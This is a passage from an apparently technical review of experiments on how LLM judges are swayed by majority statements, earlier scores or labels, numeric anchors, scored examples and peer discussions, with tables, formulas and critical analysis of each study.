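A fairer test compares the same model with thinking turned on and off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with Qwen 3, a family of open models. They compared accuracy at three sizes but tested for bias only with the largest, which has 4 billion parameters and is small for a judge. They drew 1,000 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For the bandwagon test, they added the sentence "90% of people believe that Assistant A/B is better in this question" below the answers, with one of the two letters filled in.

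The paper's "consistency" measure is the robustness rate, given here in percent. The table also includes the paper's control, an irrelevant note that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter.

| Type of task | Majority statement, thinking off | Majority statement, thinking on | Irrelevant note, thinking off | Irrelevant note, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
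| Hard chat | 79.2 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Safety | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning | 84.5 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
| Average | 86.6 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 93.8 |

The majority statement changed 13 verdicts in 100 with thinking off and 8 with it on. Jayarao and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking makes a judge less biased. But the irrelevant animal-shelter note also changed fewer verdicts with thinking on, 6 in 100 instead of 11. The majority statement changed only 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than the note with thinking off, and 2.0 more with it on. We would expect this pattern if thinking widens the judge's margins but leaves the influence of the majority statement about the same.

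The reasoning tasks, which are mathematics and programming problems, fit this explanation best. Thinking raised the model's accuracy on them from 77% to 96% with no cue in the prompt, and its verdicts became much steadier against both kinds of added sentence. Any effect specific to the majority statement is easiest to see in hard chat, where the two answers differ in subtle ways. There, the majority statement changed about five more verdicts per 100 than the irrelevant note did, whether thinking was on or off. That gap was measured on only part of the 1,000 examples, so it could be partly chance.

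The experiment also lacks a blind repetition, and its rates do not measure how many changed verdicts moved towards the named assistant. Thinking multiplied the 4-billion-parameter model's computation by 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the task, which is a fairly small increase for what it achieved.

### When the judge cites the majority

Reasoning models write out their steps, so researchers can check whether those steps mention the majority statement. Wang and colleagues use a condensed example to illustrate the reasoning of R1 and the Llama model trained to reason. The question is what Captain Corelli has a passion for. Both answers give music and romance, and answer A adds that the context makes this evident. The prompt includes the statement that 90% of people prefer A, although B is the preferred answer in the data set.

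The model first writes that both answers contain the same facts. It then writes, "I notice 90% preferred Answer A, suggesting I'm missing something." After that, it gives A credit for its context and its claim of evidence, and chooses A, in line with the majority.

This example shows that a reasoning model can treat the majority statement as evidence and then look for merits in the popular answer. It does not show that the statement caused the verdict, because a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever determined its answer, and this judge might have chosen the longer answer anyway. It also cannot show how often this happens, since it is a single shortened example, to which the researchers added stage labels such as "social influence" and "criteria shift". The example makes the drop in R1's accuracy easier to understand, but the drop itself is the evidence for an effect.

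A judge that doesn't mention the majority in its reasoning may still have been swayed by it. In an example from *Chain-of-Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model that writes an explanation with its verdict, compares two ways of telling a five-year-old about a Formula One article. The prompt included a claim that 90% of annotators rated the plain summary as significantly better, but a playful version with toy cars is labeled as better in the data set. GPT-4o-mini chose the summary, explaining that it was clear and that the toy cars might confuse a child. It never mentioned the annotators, so searching its explanation for signs of conformity would turn up nothing, whether or not the claim had swayed it.

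### Models released in 2026

The October 2026 rerun by Lukassen and colleagues seems to be the only published test of the majority statement on judges released in 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 1 verdict per 100 beyond chance, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 3, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each changed 6. None of the five is far enough above 5 per 100 to count as biased under the researchers' rule.

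These low numbers should not be attributed to reasoning, because GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from 2024, changed only 3 verdicts per 100 in the same test. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15. All of the judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Two of them also require hidden reasoning, which the researchers tested only at low effort. They warn that more effort, or a prompt that asks only for the verdict, might change the results.

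One comparison in the rerun hints that writing an explanation before deciding reduces the bias. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B that write no explanation, changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, against 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. But the two models also had further training, received the request in a different form and gave their verdicts in a different way. Lukassen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design which difference caused the bias.

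*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) is the closest to an on-off comparison in recent frontier models. It compares the moral verdicts of five reasoning-trained models with thinking on and off. Agreement between the models was almost the same in both modes, at 0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Thinking made the verdicts of three models less dependent on demographic details and made none more dependent. This resembles the extra steadiness that Jayarao and colleagues found, but the study did not test claims about what other people prefer.

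In the same experiment, "thinking on" covered very different amounts of reasoning. The models averaged between 33 and 2,639 reasoning tokens per call, and 33 tokens is a sentence or two. A comparison between providers therefore mixes the effect of enabling reasoning with the effect of how much each model reasons.

No published test appears to cover the largest flagship models of late 2026, or to vary any 2026 judge's reasoning effort while the prompt contains a majority statement. Lukassen and colleagues have released their prompts and code, so the second kind of test would be easy to run.

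## Experiments that show the judge an earlier score or label

An earlier score or label gives a judge more precise information than a majority statement, which contains no grade. Working systems are also more likely to leave an earlier score or label in a judge's prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues published the most direct test in August 2026. Seven of their eight judges gave the same answers lower scores when the prompt contained a low score from an earlier evaluation. In a second experiment, on a company's own data, a judge that saw an earlier model's wrong labels corrected about half as many of them as a judge that did not see them. The judge in that experiment never saw a correct earlier label, so the result doesn't show whether a second judge should see the first one's verdict.

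### Twenty texts and a random earlier score

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote one answer per task. The researchers asked it for "competent but not exceptional" work, which would normally score between 3 and 5 on their 0–5 scale, and replaced any answer that was excellent or poor. Every condition used the same answers, so any difference between conditions comes from the rest of the prompt.

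Each judge scored each answer under three prompts. The blind prompt contained nothing about earlier evaluations. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third added that notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score that the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under the pass mark of 4.0. They made 100 calls for each combination of judge, answer, prompt and temperature, using four temperatures from 0 to 2. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

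A hundred repeated calls give a precise mean for one text but no information about other texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 20 texts, not the calls. The table shows how much the third condition changed each judge's mean score and the share of scores that reached the pass mark, compared with blind scoring.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
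|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

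The count of seven judges out of eight includes two weak cases. The intervals for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B barely exclude zero, and a drop of 0.025 on a five-point scale has no practical importance. The other five judges moved by about a quarter of a point or more. Claude-4.5-Sonnet moved the most, but its wide interval means the drop varied a lot between texts. GPT-4.1's drop was smaller and much more uniform.

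Neither model size nor reasoning predicts how far a judge's scores move. The smallest Llama model's scores moved by a quarter of a point, while the scores of the two larger ones hardly moved. The scores of DeepSeek-R1, the only judge in the group known for long reasoning, moved about as much as the smallest Llama's. Temperature made no clear difference either. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

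The average drop did depend on the type of task: it was 0.047 points for code review, 0.282 for creative writing, 0.322 for summarization and 0.338 for factual questions. Code is easier to check than prose, so the small drop for code review fits the idea that a judge with a firm view of its own is harder to move. The large drop on factual questions fits less well, because false majority statements did little damage on factual data in the experiments with reasoning models. But those judges had to pick the correct option, while these had to grade a written answer against a rubric, which leaves room for a lower score even when the facts are right.

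The drop is not mainly a ceiling effect, in which answers score near the top of the scale and can only go down. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a mean blind score between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227 points.

### What a lower score does at the pass mark

A larger drop in score did not always bring a larger drop in pass rate. Gemma-2-9B lowered its scores by only 0.072 points but passed almost 6 fewer answers in 100. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its scores nearly four times as much, yet its pass rate fell by less. The fall in pass rate depends on how many blind scores lie just above the pass mark of 4.0, so a small drop in score can fail many answers if they cluster there. Even a large drop can fail few answers if most scores are far from 4.0.

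A failing score left in the prompt could lengthen a revision loop. As an invented example, suppose that a judge passes half of all drafts when it works blind, and that rewriting does not improve them. The program then needs two drafts on average. If the failing score stays in the prompt after a failure and lowers the pass rate for every later draft by 22 points, to 28%, the first draft still passes half the time, but a failure is followed by an average of 1/0.28, or about 3.6, more drafts. The overall average rises to 1 + 0.5 × 3.6, or 2.8 drafts. The extra rounds cost money, and a developer who looked at the log would see the writing model fail repeatedly, with no sign that the judge had become stricter.

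All of the prior scores were failing, so the experiment did not test whether a high prior score would raise verdicts by a similar amount. That question matters in other settings, such as a panel where a later judge reads an earlier judge's favorable verdict.

### Whether the value of the score matters

A prior score of 1 should lower a judge's verdict more than a prior score of 3.9, unless the judge reacts only to the fact that the earlier score was a failing one. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, chosen because the effect there was large. GPT-4.1's output includes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the researchers could see how likely it was to start its score with each digit.

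The experiment consisted of 100 calls in the blind condition, 100 with the revision notice alone, and 100 at each of the prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The mean score was 5.00 in the blind condition, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.358 with a prior score. In the blind condition, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 a probability of 0.074. With a prior score in the prompt, the digit 4 had a probability of 1.000 after rounding. The choice among the four prior scores made almost no difference.

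Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern, in which seeing a prior score changes the verdict but how high that score is hardly matters. The switch from 5 to 4 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The mean informed score was 4.358 although the first digit was practically always 4, so the decimals were not all zero and may have varied, and the published probabilities do not cover them. If GPT-4.1 had averaged the two scores, with three quarters of the weight on its blind score of 5 and one quarter on the prior score, its verdict would have been 4.0 at a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.7 at a prior score of 3.9. The verdict would clearly have moved towards the prior score, but its first digit would have been 4 throughout.

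GPT-4.1 behaved much like this on another task. In a trial of remedies in the same paper, it scored one summary with the same four prior scores. The blind mean was 4.245 and the informed mean was 3.817. With the ordinary prompt, each extra point in the prior score raised the verdict by 0.267 points. The average prior score was 2.475, 1.77 points below the blind mean, and the verdict fell by 0.429 points, or 24% of that distance. A judge that put a quarter of the weight on the prior score would produce about the same slope and drop. If the relationship is linear, a prior score of 1.0 would lower the verdict to about 3.4, while a prior score of 3.9 would leave it at about 4.2, almost the blind verdict and still a pass.

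The size of the prior score clearly mattered on one task, and on another the measurement was too coarse to rule out an effect. Tests on three Llama models do not resolve this. The smallest showed a faint version of the GPT-4.1 pattern, and the other two barely reacted to the block at all, so there was almost no effect for the score's value to change.

The whole numerical experiment is also confounded, because the block with the prior score included an attempt number and the revision notice alone did not. A judge might mark down an answer because it is a fourth attempt, whatever the earlier score was. In the creative-writing test, the revision notice accounted for 0.20 of the 0.64 points lost, and the attempt number and score together accounted for the other 0.44. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the effects requires a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.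 The best evidence that the score itself had some influence is the slope on the summarization task, where the attempt number was always 2.

### A second judge for messages that already have a label

The company experiment used 441 messages from the campaign-sorting system, which people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's first model, a classifier built on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

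For the 222 errors, the informed judge saw the wrong label that the first model had given. For each of the 219 correct cases, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of messages. The "cued label" is the wrong label that the informed judge saw, and the blind rows count how often GPT-4.1 chose that label without seeing it.

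| Messages | Condition | Correct label | Cued label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 first-model errors | blind | 48 | 146 | 28 |
| 222 first-model errors | revision notice only | 51 | 146 | 25 |
| 222 first-model errors | first model's wrong label shown | 25 | 181 | 16 |
| 219 first-model successes | blind | 167 | 25 | 27 |
| 219 first-model successes | assigned wrong label shown | 150 | 41 | 28 |

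On messages the first model had mislabelled, the blind judge chose the right label 21.62% of the time and the informed judge 11.26%. The revision notice alone made no real difference. On messages the first model had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its number of correct labels by a net 17. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly when blind, it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 (10.18%, with an interval from about 6% to 15%).

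These data are better evidence of influence than the numerical scores, because the attempt number cannot explain a shift toward one particular label. In the second group, the researchers chose the cued label at random from the two wrong ones. GPT-4.1's use of the cued label rose from 25 messages to 41, while its use of the other wrong label stayed about the same, at 27 and 28. A vague signal that something was wrong with the message, or chance changes between calls, would have raised both.

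GPT-4.1 followed the first model's real mistakes far more readily than the assigned ones. Working blind, it disagreed with the first model on 76 of the 222 errors. After it saw the first model's label, it disagreed on 41, a 46% drop. On messages the first model had labeled correctly, GPT-4.1 chose a label other than the assigned wrong one in 194 cases when blind and in 178 after seeing it, an 8% drop. This is probably because real mistakes tend to be plausible, while a label picked at random is more often one that the message clearly rules out. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the first model on 146 messages when blind, and many of the other 76 were probably close calls.

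### Whether the second judge should see the first label

The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, but half of the earlier labels in the real system were correct. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the second judge should always work blind. The published counts are enough to calculate how much correct labels would have to help for the second judge to do as well with earlier labels as without them.

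Without seeing the first model's label, GPT-4.1 is right on 48 of the messages the first model got wrong and 167 of the 219 it got right, for a total of 215 out of 441. When GPT-4.1 sees the label, it is right on only 25 of the messages the first model got wrong. To reach the same total of 215, it would have to be right on 190 of the 219 messages the first model got right, or 86.8%, compared with 76.3% for the blind judge. Seeing the correct label would have to fix 23 of the 52 messages in this group that the blind judge got wrong.

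Nobody measured whether a correct label would fix the judge's mistakes, but the two rates above give a rough range. If a correct label removed 46% of the disagreements, as the first model's wrong labels did, it would fix the verdict on about 24 messages and bring the informed judge to 216, level with the blind one. If it removed only 8%, it would fix 4 and bring the informed judge to 196. The higher rate seems more likely because the message itself supports a correct label, but the informed judge could still have come out slightly ahead or well behind.

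The break-even point also depends on the quality of the first model. Let $a$ be the share of messages that the first model labels correctly, and $r$ the share of those that the informed judge also gets right. If the other rates stay as they were in the experiment, the informed judge is more accurate than the blind one when

$$r > 0.763 + 0.104 \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

With $a$ at about one half, as here, this gives 86.8%. If the first model were right on 90% of messages, 77.4% would be enough, barely more than the blind judge achieves. If the first model were right on fewer than about 30%, the informed judge could not break even, since $r$ would have to exceed 100%. Seeing an earlier verdict therefore helps more when that verdict is reliable. In practice the rates would be unlikely to stay constant, because a better first model makes different mistakes.

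The first model alone was right on 219 messages, four more than the blind GPT-4.1, so replacing every label with GPT-4.1's would have gained nothing. A second judge of this quality is more useful for finding messages that a person should look at. The blind GPT-4.1 disagreed with the first model on 128 messages, and the first model was wrong on 76 of them. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would therefore find 76 errors with a blind second judge, compared with 41 with an informed one. The informed judge would probably raise fewer false alarms than the blind judge's 52, which would save the reviewer time, but the 35 additional errors it would miss make a strong case for keeping the judge blind for this use.

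The sample probably doesn't reflect ordinary traffic. None of the first model's 219 correct labels was "compliant", which is odd for a filter that presumably handles mostly acceptable messages. The data also come from a single company, and the experiment used only one second judge.

Accuracy can also overstate an informed judge's ability. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which the prompt states a number and the test scores the model on whether its count of errors in a passage matches that number. A model could do well by repeating the number without finding a single error. Similarly, a second judge that copied every label it saw would have scored 219 on the company's messages, beating the blind judge but adding nothing to the first model's work.

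### Anchoring in numerical estimates

Research on anchoring in language models started with estimates of numbers that the model does not know well. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number, and then give its own estimate. For example, one question asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In the other 40, an unrelated number appeared before the question, such as a slot machine result before a question about the weight of a pelican.

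For the first kind, the researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

$$\text{anchoring index} = \left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

This is the slope from the wheel-of-fortune example. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, which is around the low end of the range seen in people. For the unrelated numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% in the estimate.

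By these rules, the models were anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the highest share at 61%. GPT-4o had 27%, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had the lowest shares at 25% and 22%. Unrelated numbers had less effect on the stronger models than numbers they were asked to compare with the answer. For Qwen3, the share was 5% with unrelated numbers and 33% with numbers it was asked to compare.

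The rules probably overstate anchoring a little. Both measures use absolute values, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counts the same as one that moved towards it. Huang and colleagues mention that this happened on a few questions. The 20% rule for unrelated numbers also compares individual answers, which vary between calls even without an anchor, although the significance test guards against counting pure noise.

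Three of their models also appear among the judges of Kapetanovic and colleagues, but they rank differently in the two studies. Llama-3.1-8B was anchored on 35% of the estimation questions, but its scores as a judge did not change. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25% of the questions and lowered its scores by 0.269 points. Qwen2.5-7B was anchored on 40% and lowered its scores by 0.233. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer should not choose a judge by how well it resists anchors in general-knowledge questions. A model estimating the number of fjords relies on vague memory, while a judge has the answer and the rubric in front of it. A prior score also has a social meaning that a number from a slot machine lacks, because it implies that somebody has already failed the answer.

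### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, with a method called causal tracing. They first ran the model on a normal prompt and stored its internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each word. They then ran it again after adding random noise to the representations of the key words, which changed its prediction. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, and each time put back the stored activation for one word at one layer. The measure of how much that word mattered at that layer is

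$$\Delta D = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{noisy}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large $\Delta D$ means that restoring this single activation brought the prediction most of the way back to normal.

The anchor number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the first half of the model's 32 layers and hardly at all after that. Words naming the subject of the question mattered at least as much. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring in language models is shallow, arising in early word-level processing rather than later reasoning, and that reasoning can weaken it. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had less effect. This is consistent with their conclusion, but it could equally mean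 that the model mentions a number when it relies on it.

The evidence for shallowness comes from one model and ten questions, all picked because they had already shown an effect. The method also somewhat favours early layers. A transformer gradually copies information from each word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer, so restoring a word at its original position has less and less effect in later layers, whatever the word is.

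Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested anchoring in four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that gave one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of X's of the same token length. This control, which the experiment with prior scores lacked, isolates the effect of the number itself.

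All four models moved towards both the low and the high anchor. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's average estimate moved towards the low anchor by 14% of the range of options and towards the high one by 20%. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%. Llama's smaller shifts are consistent with its steadiness as a judge, though the anchor here was an unrelated number, which is a different kind of cue.

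To find where the effect arises, the researchers measured the gap between the model's internal scores for the correct option and the anchor option, and estimated how much each connection between components helped narrow that gap. In the Llama models, the important connections started mostly in earlier layers, which partly matches Huang and colleagues' findings. In the Qwen models, they started in middle and late layers, so anchoring is not shallow in every model. Within each model, nearly the same connections mattered for low and high anchors. Instruction tuning left their general location unchanged but altered which individual connections mattered most, so a correction built for a base model may not work on the instruction-tuned version that people use.

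Owusu and colleagues also cite a result from earlier work by two of them that may be more useful for understanding judges. Models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and gave way when they were unsure, even if they were right. The simple model of margins predicts this, and the result suggests that a prior score does the most harm to verdicts that were already close. No one has yet traced the effect inside a model that is grading an answer.

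### Scored examples added on purpose

Some developers put a scored example in the prompt, hoping it will keep the judge's scoring consistent. The example's score belongs to a different answer, so the judge cannot simply copy it. In April 2026, Lail and Markham tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call. It got a question right only if the good answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for the top score counted as an error.

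For each question, the researchers picked another question from the same category, had the judge score one of its answers, and inserted that question, answer and score into the prompt. They tried a good answer, a bad answer, one of each, and a good answer from a different category. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent with one call per answer and with the average of eight calls.

| Example in the prompt | One call | Average of eight calls |
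|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| Good answer | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Bad answer | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| One of each | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Good answer, other category | 72.4 | 81.7 |

With one call, every kind of example raised accuracy, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The margin of error for each figure is about two points, so only the consistent direction suggests that the gain is real. The gain disappeared with eight calls. Lail and Markham write that all variants then fall within 0.2 points of the judge without an example, but their table puts the good-answer example half a point below that judge. They explain that a scored example reduces the noise in a single call, and that averaging eight calls reduces it more. Adding one sentence about what to look for in each category helped more than any example, and still added about two points with eight calls.

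This experiment provides little evidence about anchoring because it measures only the ranking. The same example was in the prompt for all four answers to a question. If it lowered all four scores by half a point, the good answer would still come first and accuracy would not change. The researchers do not report the average scores, so the example could have shifted them substantially even though accuracy stayed flat.

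A test that did look at the scores themselves found large changes. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) first noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then gave five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a reference answer marked with a score of 5. On two data sets, this changed between 35% and 49% of the scores. The average change over all answers was 0.4 to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison prompt had no reference answer, and a good one can legitimately show a judge what a response is missing, so the change may come from the content of the reference answer as much as from the 5 next to it.

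Some of these changes also come from the judges' ordinary instability. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 22% to 46% of the scores on the same data. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the scores repeatable, but Lail and Markham found that averaging eight GPT-5.4 calls at that setting raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so its answers still varied. Even so, the reference answer changed more scores than the reversed list did in nine of the ten comparisons.

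Taken at face value, the two experiments are compatible. A scored example may shift all the scores while barely changing the order of the answers. A developer who only ranks answers can add one with little risk, but also with little benefit if the judge already averages several calls. A developer who uses a fixed pass mark would need to reset it whenever the example changes, because a shift in the scores changes which answers pass.

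## Experiments that hold the answer fixed and reveal what others said

In the experiments so far, the prompt told the judge directly that most people preferred an answer or that an earlier evaluation had given it a low score. A judge in a multi-agent system, where several language models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer, may see the discussion instead. Guerra and Hu (2026), in *The Evaluator Is Part of the Experiment*, had judges rate the same answers with and without such a discussion in the prompt. The judges reacted in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if judges simply go along with others. The discussion had also changed the answers, so a rating at the end of such a system combines the discussion's effect on the answer with its effect on the judge.

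### Six scripted peers

A language model (the agent) answers a question in its own words, sees answers from six peers, and then answers again. The researchers script the peers so that all six support the correct answer, all six support the same wrong answer, or they split three against three. Half of the prompts give the peers labels that suggest authority. For comparison, the agent also answers a second time without seeing any peer answers.

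Guerra and Hu took 500 questions with known correct answers from each of three benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common false beliefs, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) acted as both agents and judges: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, accessed through an API, acted only as judges and only on TruthfulQA. Across three runs, agents wrote 36,000 answers per benchmark after seeing peers, and each open-weight judge rated all of them twice.

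The judges rated factual quality from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore style, length and tone. The blind prompt contained the question and the answer. The informed prompt also contained a statement that several people had discussed the question, followed by what the peers had written. It did not reveal whether the peers were right, or that the agent had read their writing before answering. The judges replied with only a number, so they could not reason in writing.

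These peers only gave their own answers to the question and never graded the answer being judged, so the judge has to infer whether they would approve of it.

### How the peers changed the answers

Guerra and Hu used a small classifier, trained to estimate whether one text implies another, to measure how strongly an answer supported the wrong claim. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the agent's final answer implied the chosen wrong answer.

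| Benchmark | No peers | Six right peers | Three right, three wrong | Six wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 14.2 | 9.0 | 17.5 | 32.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 32.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 14.6 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 35.0 |

When six peers gave the wrong answer, support for it more than doubled on every benchmark. When three gave the wrong answer and three gave the right one, support for the wrong answer rose by only two or three points, so wrong peers had most of their effect when no peer disagreed.

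Right peers helped much less than wrong peers hurt, partly because they had less room to change the figure. Starting from 14%, right peers could lower it by at most 14 points, while wrong peers could raise it by up to 86. As a share of the possible change, right peers had a larger effect than wrong peers on TruthfulQA (37% against 21%) and a far smaller one on the other two benchmarks (4% to 6% against 21% to 24%). *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) similarly reports that unanimous wrong peers made models abandon correct answers much more often than unanimous right peers made them abandon wrong ones, and that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

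Wrong peers can make an agent's response worse without changing its answer. One agent, asked what happens if you see a single magpie, wrote that tradition associates it with bad luck, but that this is a superstition and magpies have no such meaning. The peers then claimed that saying "Good morning, Mr. Magpie" wards off the bad luck. In its new answer, the agent recommended the greeting, called it a traditional superstition, and dropped the remark that magpies have no such meaning. A count of changed answers would probably miss this, because both versions link a single magpie with bad luck. Among the TruthfulQA revisions that followed wrong peers and that such a count would treat as unchanged, 9% lost at least one point in the blind ratings.

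Guerra and Hu also varied how they presented the same content to the agent. Attributing it to named people lowered the blind ratings of the revised answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and authority labels lowered them by another 0.03 to 0.04. Repeating the content six times without names made almost no difference. These results may not conflict with *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, which found that an unattributed line moved a model more than a named speaker did, because that paper counted how often the model adopted a wrong answer, while Guerra and Hu measured quality. On TruthfulQA, presenting the content as a discussion among peers lowered quality even when the peers were right, so this framing seems to have made the answers worse in general, not just pulled them towards a false claim.

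### One number for each judge's reaction

The peers changed the answers, so comparing ratings across conditions cannot isolate the peers' effect on the judge. Guerra and Hu instead compare each judge's informed rating with its blind rating of the same answer, and summarize the difference as one number per judge, $\gamma$. It is positive if the judge tends to rate answers higher after seeing six right peers and lower after seeing six wrong ones, and negative if the judge tends to do the reverse.

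Judges also differ in how they use a five-point scale, and the statistical model has to allow for that. It gives each answer $i$ an estimated quality $\theta_i$, and each judge $j$ a severity $\beta_j$ and a discrimination $\alpha_j$, which is how sharply the judge separates good answers from poor ones. The judge's inclination to give a high rating is then

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + I\,\gamma_j d_i$$

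where $I$ is 1 for an informed rating and 0 for a blind one, and $d_i$ is +1 if all the peers were right, 0 if they split and −1 if all were wrong. A set of cutpoints converts $\mu_{ij}$ into probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. In a blind rating the last term disappears, so $\gamma_j$ captures only what the discussion adds.

Adding $\gamma$ to $\mu$ multiplies the odds of reaching any given rating by $e^{\gamma}$. Mistral-7B's $\gamma$ on TruthfulQA was +0.637, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If the model had a 50% chance of rating an answer 5 without seeing any peers, that chance would be about 65% after it saw six right peers and 35% after it saw six wrong ones.

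The table shows how the six judges compare.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | positive |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | positive |
| Gemma-2-9B | negative | negative |
| Llama-3.1-8B | negative | negative |
| GPT-4o | negative | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | negative | not tested |

The effects for the two OpenAI models were small and were estimated separately on a subset of the data, so only their signs can be compared with those of the other models. The signs do not depend on judges favoring agents from their own model family. When the researchers removed every rating in which the judge and agent shared a family, all 12 combinations of open-weight judge and benchmark kept their signs.

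### What a negative sign can mean

Guerra and Hu do not propose a cause for the negative signs. One possible cause is a contrast effect, in which an answer looks weaker next to six right ones and stronger next to six wrong ones. Another is a penalty for copying, in which the judge marks down an answer that repeats what the peers wrote. The table shows how each of these, and plain following, would move a rating.

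| Judge's habit | Right peers, answer agrees | Right peers, answer differs | Wrong peers, answer agrees | Wrong peers, answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the peers | up | down | up | down |
| Penalizes copying | down | no change | down | no change |
| Contrast effect | down | down | up | up |

Contrast always gives a negative $\gamma$. For the other two habits, the sign depends on how many answers agree with the peers. Let $p_R$ be the share that agree when the peers are right, and $p_W$ the share that agree when they are wrong. Suppose a follower adds $f$ points to an answer that agrees and takes $f$ points off one that differs. On average it changes ratings by $f(2p_R - 1)$ after right peers and by $f(2p_W - 1)$ after wrong peers. Half the difference between the two, which is what $\gamma$ reflects, is

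$$f(p_R - p_W)$$

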